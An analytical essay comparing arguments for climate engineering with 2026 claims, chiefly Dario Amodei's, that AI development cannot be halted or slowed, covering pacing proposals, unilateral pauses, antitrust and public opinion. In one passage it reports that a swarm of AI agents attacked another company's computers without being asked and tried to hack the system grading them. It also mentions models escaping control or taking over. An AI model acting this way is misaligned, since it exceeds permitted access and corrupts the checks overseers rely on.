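1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. There has been little progress on cutting them.
3. There is little reason to think that this will soon change.
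4. If it doesn't, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and climate engineering.
5. Both are bad.
6. Climate engineering is less bad.
7. So people who are forced to choose should choose climate engineering.
8. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research begins soon.
9. So serious research should begin soon.

Gardiner, a philosopher, doesn't conclude that the research is wrong. He wants to show that the argument is much less decisive than it looks.

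One problem is that the research may affect whether the emergency in step 4 arises. If governments come to believe that sulphur will rescue them, they may do even less to cut emissions. Large projects also tend to keep going once started, because people want to justify what they have spent and because the institutions involved exist to promote them.

The emergency also hasn't happened yet, so there is time to prevent it or to prepare in other ways. Someone who expects a child to fall into a pond can build a wall instead of waiting to pull the child out. Gardiner suggests a crash programme to produce very cheap clean energy by 2030, a reserve of solar panels for emergencies, and an international programme to help climate refugees. Step 8 is only the claim that climate engineering needs research, and it doesn't follow that this is the best way to help future people. A defender may answer that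 governments won't pay for any of these alternatives. Gardiner asks why, if politics is that hopeless, anyone should expect a moderate research programme to turn out well.

He is also suspicious of the word "we", because the people who would have to choose between two evils mostly belong to later generations than the people who are letting the emergency develop. Someone who puts others in danger through a moral failure owes them more than a bad way out. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or have to take greater risks itself to spare them. It would owe still more if it had failed to cut emissions partly because it knew its successors would have a lesser evil available.

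Gardiner imagines a family that reasons the same way, to show that something is wrong with the form of the argument. Climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and the family might then have to choose between starving and fighting. Fighting would be less bad, but they won't be able to fight unless they prepare now. They conclude that they should build a fortified camp, take the children out of school and train them in combat. Gardiner thinks this would plausibly be an evasion of responsibility while people can still prevent the chaos.

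His most contentious objection is that some choices mar a person's life even if the person chooses correctly. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children to save, and she never recovers. If there are such choices, forcing one on somebody may be a special kind of wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a justified choice can mar someone's life, and Gardiner only hints at why climate engineering might be a choice of this kind. The objections about other options and about compensation are stronger because they don't depend on this idea.

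### A nonideal defence

Morrow and Svoboda think advocates of climate engineering have a better argument than an appeal to emergencies. In *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory* (2016), they use what Wiens calls clinical theory, which looks for feasible remedies for actual injustices. Unlike the transitional theory that Rawls and Simmons had in mind, clinical theory doesn't aim at institutions that meet an ideal, according to a review of Svoboda's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

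A policy passes their test if it reduces an injustice, is politically feasible and is morally permissible. It is permissible only if the wrong it does is proportionate to the wrong it prevents and no feasible alternative is better from the standpoint of justice. In a summary for the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, they suggest that Robin Hood's robberies would pass but that murdering Prince John would not, because it would be disproportionate and there were better alternatives.

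Morrow and Svoboda define a feasible alternative in a way that makes it hard to dismiss one as unpopular. An advocate of a policy has a feasible and better alternative if three things are true:

- The alternative has a better ratio of injustice relieved to injustice caused.
- The advocate would have a reasonable chance of getting it enacted by investing as much in promoting it as morality requires.
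- The advocate has that much to invest.

The more good an alternative would do, the more effort it deserves. Political resistance therefore doesn't give anyone "carte blanche to enact unjust alternatives", especially if the resistance comes from the wrongdoers. An AI company that has spent a million dollars promoting a treaty and a hundred million opposing regulation can't use the treaty's failure to show that it had no better option.

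The test gives different results for different technologies. Morrow and Svoboda find fairly strong support for removing a modest amount of carbon dioxide from the air, if this becomes cheap enough and governments also cut emissions as much as they can. More cautiously, they consider letting poor countries burn more fossil fuel for a few decades to escape poverty, and removing the extra carbon dioxide later. Later generations would then have to remove it or suffer the warming, and nobody has yet shown that removal can work on the necessary scale.

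They find only weak support for reflecting sunlight, at least by powerful methods such as Crutzen's. It is politically feasible because a few strong states could probably do it without anyone else's agreement. But acting this way would tend to be unjust, because those states would exclude people whose rainfall might change and would probably choose the amount of cooling that suited themselves. Giving everyone a say would be fairer, but it would make agreement much harder to reach, so the just versions tend to be infeasible.

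Stratospheric sulfur injections may also be difficult to stop. Crutzen thought that people could end them at short notice if there were bad side effects, and that the atmosphere would recover within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had been building up in the meantime, a sudden stop would cause very rapid warming. Gardiner mentions that many scientists think the world would in effect be committed to continuing the injections indefinitely.

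Patrick Taylor Smith, in *Who May Geoengineer*, asks instead what people who suffer severe climate injustice may do to protect their basic rights. His account can justify radical responses, including risky attempts to cool the planet. So it matters who claims that there is no alternative. A low-lying country that has emitted very little can truthfully say that it can't make the large emitters stop, but a large emitter that says the same is partly describing its own conduct.

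### Were emission cuts infeasible?

Crutzen's prediction has held up. SRM360's *Different Takes*, a collection of researchers' reflections published in 2026, reports that carbon dioxide emissions reached a record high in 2025, more than 25% above their 2006 level. This might seem to show that large cuts had been infeasible all along. The political scientist Ina Möller recalls in the collection that in 1983, well before Crutzen wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency judged major cuts economically and politically unfeasible and recommended adapting to a warmer climate.

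Rising emissions don't show that the world couldn't have made the cuts. On the conditional account, feasibility depends on what would have happened if governments had seriously tried, and most of the large emitters didn't try very hard. Where countries made more effort, the results are fairly encouraging. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990, partly by giving up coal, although some of the goods it uses now come from factories abroad. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, which suggests that the economic obstacles of 1983 were soft constraints that investment could weaken. None of this proves that a worldwide cut of 60–80% was feasible by now, since that would have required China, India and the United States to act as well, and it was difficult to get them all to do so.

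What is feasible also depends on what people have already done. Hamlin calls this path dependence, meaning that an option may be open today only if people took a certain path earlier. Crutzen himself noted that if emissions kept growing, larger cuts would be needed later. A gradual reduction would have been enough if it had begun in 1983, but it is no longer enough. People who wrongly judge an option infeasible can therefore make it infeasible by acting on that judgement.

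It is harder to say whether research on climate engineering encouraged governments to delay, as Gardiner feared. Emissions were rising before Crutzen's essay and kept rising afterwards. Möller also points out that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were holding workshops and commissioning reports on the subject by 2003 and 2004, so the essay may have had less influence than people suppose.

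Research has grown enormously since 2006, but nobody has tried to cool the whole planet. Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric scientist who wrote one of the original commentaries on Crutzen's essay, says in the SRM360 collection that studies still suggest it may be possible to lower the average temperature by a degree or more. How the cooling would vary by region and affect rainfall and ozone is still very uncertain. Lawrence thinks people will be able to judge only "someday" whether Crutzen was wise to break the taboo. Ben Kravitz, who coordinates a large comparison of climate models, doesn't know whether anyone will ever use the technology.

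Practical difficulties also affect the risky option. Hack, McNeill and colleagues, in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, point out that most modelling assumes optimal deployment and ignores practical constraints. Comparing climate engineering at its best with emission cuts as governments actually carry them out makes climate engineering look better than it should. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by comparing a treaty that states cheat on with a superintelligence built exactly as its careful makers intended.

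### How far the parallel with AI goes

In both debates, people agree about what would be best, expect governments not to do it, and conclude that someone should prepare or carry out a riskier plan. Most of Gardiner's objections therefore apply to AI. A careful company that joins the race may speed it up, much as research on climate engineering might weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Governments that expect a dangerous race can prepare in other ways, such as developing inspection methods or planning emergency shutdowns of data centres. Developers that helped to start the race owe the public more than a safer model. The tension that Morrow and Svoboda describe also arises with AI. A single company can build superintelligence without asking anyone, which makes the plan feasible but hard to justify to the people it endangers.

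Research and use are much harder to separate with advanced AI than with climate engineering, however. Crutzen wanted research before anyone decided whether to use the technology, and a computer model of sulphur particles can't change the climate. But someone has to train a more powerful AI model to find out what it can do, and it could then be stolen or escape human control before its developer decides whether to release it. Crutzen's argument supports studying existing AI models and working out how to contain stronger ones, but it gives much less support to training the stronger ones.

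The source of the danger is different too. If everyone refrained from climate engineering, the carbon dioxide would still be in the air, and the planet would still be warming. If everyone refrained from building dangerous AI, there would be no careless rival to forestall. People could someday face a forced choice about the climate because of what earlier generations did, but what forces an AI developer's hand is largely what other developers are choosing to do now. (The difference is smaller if the purpose of building AI is to cure diseases or prevent some unrelated disaster.)

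Crutzen was also a chemist, and when he said that emissions would probably keep rising, he was describing a failure that was mostly other people's. The head of an AI company who says that development will continue is in a worse position to argue from that prediction because, like the kidnapper, they are helping to make it true.

The failure of climate policy is a poor guide to whether a halt to AI would fail. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies train the most powerful models, so a halt needs fewer parties to agree. But every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided does some good even if others emit more, whereas a halt might achieve little if one capable developer ignored it.

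Finally, AI may leave people less time to discover that they were too pessimistic. Governments that wrongly believed in 1983 that they couldn't cut emissions lost decades, but they could still start later, at a higher price. If governments wrongly believe they can't halt AI, and a developer then trains a dangerous model whose copies nobody can recall, it will be too late for governments to prevent this.

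## Claims that AI development cannot be slowed or stopped

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". In September he called for a slowdown. In November he still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic had by then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. His statements are a good test of the necessity claim because he takes the danger seriously, leads a company that builds the technology and explains his reasoning. He gives several kinds of reasons, and only some of them concern feasibility.

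### The January argument

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He wrote that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He couldn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, since AI is so valuable and nobody has a good way to enforce a deal. He also argued that even simple restrictions are hard to get through American politics because AI can earn trillions of dollars a year.

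He made one exception, for what he called a "slight moderation". Democracies could refuse to sell autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would hold the autocracies back for a few years, and the democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully, under rules that applied to all their companies.

The exception weakens the rest of the argument. A simple recipe is of little use without huge numbers of advanced chips, and export controls can work only because few countries can make those chips. The same bottleneck would help governments enforce a halt. An agreed halt is still harder than an embargo, because a country can refuse to sell chips on its own but needs a rival's consent to inspect the rival's data centres.

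Amodei's other reasons are predictions about what people will choose. He may be right that China's government would refuse to stop, but the prediction would be much stronger if someone had made a serious offer and Chinese officials had turned it down. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that people who think AI systems will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. The claim that states will inevitably race also rests on an argument about incentives. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that claim holds under some assumptions and fails under others.

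Amodei also saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, if stronger evidence of imminent danger appeared. If that action could include a halt, he can't have thought a halt strictly impossible. Evidence of danger works mainly by changing people's minds, so he seems to have seen their unwillingness as much of the obstacle.

### The employees' request

By June, Amodei wanted more from governments. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought the government should be able to block dangerous systems.

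In late July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

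Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories were a small but senior minority of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count that puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

The signatories treated a slowdown as infeasible only for now. They couldn't slow the whole industry in 2026, so they asked for help to make that possible, as Gilabert and Gheaus would expect of people with a transitional duty. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This is more useful than saying that nobody can slow AI, because it gives a government something to work on.

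Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the statement's wording was much too mild. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. His complaint is about urgency, so someone can agree with him and still think that the tools for a general slowdown don't exist yet.

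OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that he has discussed this need with White House officials and that OpenAI helped shape the statement's language. Axios also reports that the signatories accept that no company can afford to slow down alone. A company that does so may lose customers and fall behind its competitors, but it is still able to slow down.

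### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his new position. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

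He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
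3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as each side can check what the other does.

The steps differ for a single company, an unorganised group of companies and a set of states, and Amodei asks each to do roughly what it can. He adds that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners called for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

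That is a change of mind about whether a slowdown would be *useful*. Better models to study don't make China's government more willing to cooperate or an agreement easier to enforce. The largest change on feasibility is in the third step. In January Amodei couldn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop, but by September he wanted governments to try to coordinate with them on something less than a halt. Perhaps he came to think a frightening incident had made them easier to convince. Or perhaps the chance of success had always been high enough to justify trying, but he had paid it little attention while he thought there was little to gain.

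### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

None of these three arguments shows that a halt is impossible. The danger of letting authoritarian states go first is an objection to a halt that only democracies observe. The lost benefits are a drawback of halting, and a halt is unnecessary if developers can build AI safely. If Amodei were offered a worldwide halt that was certain to hold, the worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but the other two arguments would still be reasons to refuse the halt or keep it short.

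Southwood points out that deciding against an infeasible action is as inappropriate as deciding in favour of it. For example, nobody decides *not* to abolish poverty by Friday. Someone who explains why a halt would be a mistake is treating it as a choice that people could make. Amodei can still hold that a halt is infeasible and that it would be a mistake, offering the second claim in case the first is wrong. But then he needs separate evidence that a halt is infeasible, and the best he has given is in the January essay.

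In the same sentence he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Senator Bernie Sanders cited similar promises in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models' growth outstripped its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development in certain dangerous conditions. Sanders argued that those conditions had been met. Whether or not he was right, a company can't sincerely promise to do what it believes is impossible, so the claim that a halt is infeasible can apply only to a general halt, not to a halt by one of these companies.

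Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that nobody can make AI safe, so his case for continuing must rest on his confidence that careful developers can make the risks "very small". If his main reason for building AI were that someone else would build it anyway, that reason would still apply after he reached that conclusion. Carlsmith's defence, by contrast, depends on the prospect of someone else building superintelligence.

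Amodei objects to the view that AI has a fixed probability of causing disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies do. The chance of halting AI development also depends on people's choices, including some of his own.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's conduct is evidence of how much one company can slow its own AI development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before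 using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like a law requiring everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), who wants companies to stop altogether, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is extremely short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Anthropic has six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain 84 days, while the wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain between 360 and 540 days. Amodei is unwilling to accept roughly that much extra delay unless his rivals do too.

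Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. That is too simple if a delay by the most careful developer lets reckless ones take over, as in the earlier example in which the risk rose from 10% to 12%. But a two-week delay is too short to have much of this effect, and a company that can postpone a model for six weeks can't easily claim that it is unable to wait 30 days, though waiting after every model is a greater burden than delaying once. The right length depends on how each extra week changes the risk, and calling a delay "infeasible" doesn't help determine that.

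### Sorting the reasons

People have given the following reasons in 2026 for not halting or slowing AI. The right-hand column gives the most that each could establish.

| Reason | Kind | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe is simple | Technical | Nobody can erase the knowledge, though governments might still control the chips |
| Nobody can enforce a halt | Technical and institutional | A verified halt is infeasible until someone develops the means |
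| Other companies would carry on | Others' unwillingness | One company can't bring about a general halt |
| Authoritarian states would carry on | Others' unwillingness | Democracies can't halt AI worldwide by themselves |
| Agreements between companies may be illegal | Legal | Companies need the government's help with some agreements |
| No company can afford to slow alone | Cost | Slowing alone is expensive |
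| Anthropic will continue while it believes AI can be safe | The speaker's own unwillingness | Nothing about what Anthropic is able to do |
| AI will bring great benefits | Cost | A halt would delay them |
| Developers can make AI safe | Undesirability | A halt is unnecessary |

Southwood warns that mistaken ideas about feasibility excuse political agents too easily and end debate too early. People make such mistakes when they call a proposal infeasible because they think it is unlikely, costly or wrong, or when they reject one version of a proposal because a different version would fail.

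Amodei's January claim is the clearest case of treating the unlikely as impossible. His evidence supported the prediction, reasonable at the time, that governments wouldn't stop AI soon, but "untenable" suggests there was nothing to discuss. The employees' statement comes closer to treating a disadvantage as an impossibility when readers shorten "can't afford to slow alone" to "can't slow". The November sentence includes both "infeasible" and "undesirable", but the reasons that follow mostly support "undesirable".

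Mowshowitz lists three standard objections to an immediate pause: coordination is too hard, AI's potential is too great to give up, and AI doesn't have enough potential to need a pause. A critic can't consistently make both of the last two objections. If AI is too weak to be dangerous, it is probably also too weak to cure most diseases within a few years, and a pause would sacrifice much less than its opponents fear.

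### A critical and a charitable reading

Critics see the 2026 statements as a company's excuses for doing what it wanted anyway. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that people should act as if the most dangerous scenarios might be real unless there was enough evidence that they weren't. By January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support much stronger action. Mowshowitz adds that the January essay didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later, although building it would have restrained nobody in the meantime.

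Commercial motives could explain some of these claims. Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a chief executive with new shareholders has good reason to tell them that a halt won't happen. Some people also suspect that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products or get rid of smaller competitors.

That suspicion is hard to sustain. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. This is good evidence that he sincerely believes AI is dangerous, but weaker evidence that he is right about what is feasible, since a sincere person can also find it convenient to believe that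 the alternatives are unworkable.

On a more charitable reading, Amodei changed his mind in response to new events. In January he had seen neither the summer's acceleration nor the attack on Hugging Face. He had already allowed for some moderation, and the year or two he now hopes to gain is similar to the few years' lead he wanted from export controls. He also accepted a delay at Anthropic before any law required it, and asked for legislation that would bind the company along with its rivals.

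Both readings have some merit. The charitable one explains the timing better, because a company that wanted only an excuse had no need to change its position. But the claim has narrowed, which should worry anyone who relied on the January version. In January, Amodei ruled out both stopping and substantially slowing. By November he ruled out only stopping and pausing, and was asking Congress for speed limits. If "substantially slowing" could go from untenable to necessary so quickly, people should hesitate to treat the November judgement about a halt as final.

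The argument about China has also shifted since January, when China's progress was presented as a reason democracies couldn't slow down much. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now answers that there are other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. China's progress is now one consideration to weigh against others, as it should have been from the start.

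### Which kind of unilateral halt?

The same autumn, people who agreed about the danger disagreed about what a single company should do. Häggström and others support a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Alexander opposes it, but he does not favor racing either. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

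His fallback, "plan C", is for those companies to build dangerous AI with as long a lead as possible, spend the lead on safety, and release the AI just before their rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this is functionally the same as ordinary racing. As Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, puts the shared reasoning, powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. The plans could have different results if the careful company really did spend its lead on safety. But rivals can't know in advance whether it will, so they have much the same reason to speed up in either case. (Amodei denies that his own strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.)

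Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop. Alexander's reason is that stopping alone would leave the race to less careful companies. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that this argument works only against the crudest version of a unilateral pause. Irving says a company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else paused. It could also define the pause in its own terms, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

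This is Southwood's point about versions of a proposal, and invented figures show how much it matters. Earlier, building carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, a successful general halt 2%, and a failed attempt 12%, so an attempt was worthwhile only if it had more than a 20% chance of success. Suppose that the 12% applies when a careful company stops for good and nobody follows. If it stops for three months and then resumes, a failure might raise the risk only to 10.2%. The threshold is then

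(10.2 − 10)/(10.2 − 2) ≈ 2.4%

A permanent halt by one company needs about eight times as high a chance of success as a three-month trial, though both are "unilateral pauses".

Irving doubts that it is always easier to get a company to promise to pause only if the others do than to get it to pause on its own. Such a promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that has already stopped gives the others a clear action to respond to. In August he argued that the developers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because continuing had become so dangerous that each would do better to stop, and each that stopped would make stopping easier for the rest. He accepted that this depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but said that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks before.

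### Law and politics

Some of the obstacles are legal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to release better models more slowly could be seen as such an agreement. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

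Antitrust law is a soft constraint, and it binds some agents more than others. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, because that requires no agreement with anyone. Companies that want to slow down together do have a problem, but Congress and the administration can solve it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives some protection from antitrust law to voluntary agreements that the government approves. The companies could then share safety practices, pay for independent testing and follow a common procedure for delays. Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for a company that has asked for permission and is waiting for an answer, but not for legislators, who can change the law.

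The US administration has shifted its position slightly. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the pace of AI development. But evaluators could help verify a slowdown, and the hotline bears directly on the January argument because two governments that exchange warnings about accidents have accepted that they share a danger. Inspecting each other's data centres would be a much larger step, and China's part in the hotline is very weak evidence about whether it would accept a halt.

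Sanders ended his August letter by warning that the Senate would act if the companies didn't. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Reason*'s *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay*, Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

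Public opinion gives such bills some support. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast. A year earlier, more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may still oppose a ban, or care more about prices and jobs at the next election. Even so, an American politician can't easily claim that voters make any slowdown impossible.

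### The case for and against a feasible halt

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published the draft agreement that Barnett later used as a model. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce its limits on training, chips and research. The researchers thought this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect immediately, but they found that the political will was missing. Scher and Thiergart's ratings of inspection methods fit this finding, since few technical obstacles seemed likely to last more than several years.

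However, a halt has to hold everywhere that large numbers of chips exist, and for as long as the danger lasts. The temptation to cheat grows as AI becomes more valuable. The draft's cap on computation would also become less effective as algorithms improve. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a cap set in November 2025 would by now allow systems that would have needed 3 to 60 times the permitted computation at that time, unless the ban on research had slowed algorithmic progress. Even if the plan lacks only political will, that is a major obstacle, because sincere cooperation between two rival powers is very hard to secure.

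Amodei and the MIRI researchers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest, since both regard unwillingness as a large part of the obstacle. The MIRI draft is addressed to governments, and on the conditional account of feasibility, a government's own reluctance doesn't make a halt infeasible for it. Amodei is describing what other people will do, and their reluctance does count against the feasibility of a halt for him. So a general halt may well be infeasible for Anthropic acting alone but feasible, though unlikely, for the United States and China together.

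It is hard to say how unlikely a slowdown is. Within eight months, Amodei went from ruling out a substantial slowdown to demanding one, partly because of an incident in which nobody was hurt. A worse incident might change governments' positions as quickly. It might also come too late, or lead each government to race harder because it believes its own AI will be safer.

### Claims that help to make themselves true

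In his January essay, Amodei calls the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling, and more directly so.

The claim that AI development cannot be stopped can help make itself true by changing expectations. In the assurance game between two states, each did better by halting only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to halt. A state that puts that chance at 70% halts. If speeches by the other side's leaders lower its estimate to 60%, it continues, even if nothing else has changed, and so seems to confirm the leaders' claim that it would not halt. Companies can affect each other in the same way, since each confident announcement that the race will go on gives the others another reason to continue.

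Believing that a halt is impossible can also lead governments not to fund inspection research. In January, Amodei gave the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism as a reason for his view. Six months later, he signed a statement asking the government to help build one.

Statements can raise expectations too. After the employees' statement appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that people would choose a cautious path. Mowshowitz said it made him more hopeful, both because of what it might achieve and because it showed how many people would sign it. An engineer who had privately wanted a slowdown learned that more than a thousand colleagues at competing companies were willing to say so in public.

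These effects have limits. Calling a secure chip impossible may discourage people from designing one, but it doesn't make the chip impossible. Policymakers also don't always listen to Amodei, who complained in January that they had largely rejected Anthropic's requests for export controls and regulation. False optimism is dangerous too, because if a government announces a halt that it can't sustain, and the halt collapses in a month, fewer people will support the next proposal.

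Amodei has a special reason to take the effect seriously, because his company's strategy assumes that rivals respond to example. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works, one company can change how its rivals behave, so his prediction that they will build AI "nearly as fast" regardless is incomplete. He could answer that rivals will copy a cheap safety practice but not an expensive delay. That may be right, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of it.

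If AI development never stops, that alone won't show that stopping was infeasible, just as decades of rising emissions don't show that countries couldn't have cut them. An AI company leader who expects the race to continue can say so without adding much to the pressure to race, by also saying what would make the company change course. "We expect our rivals to continue, and we will stop within a week if they agree to stop and let inspectors in" makes the same forecast as "nobody can stop this", but it also offers rivals a deal.
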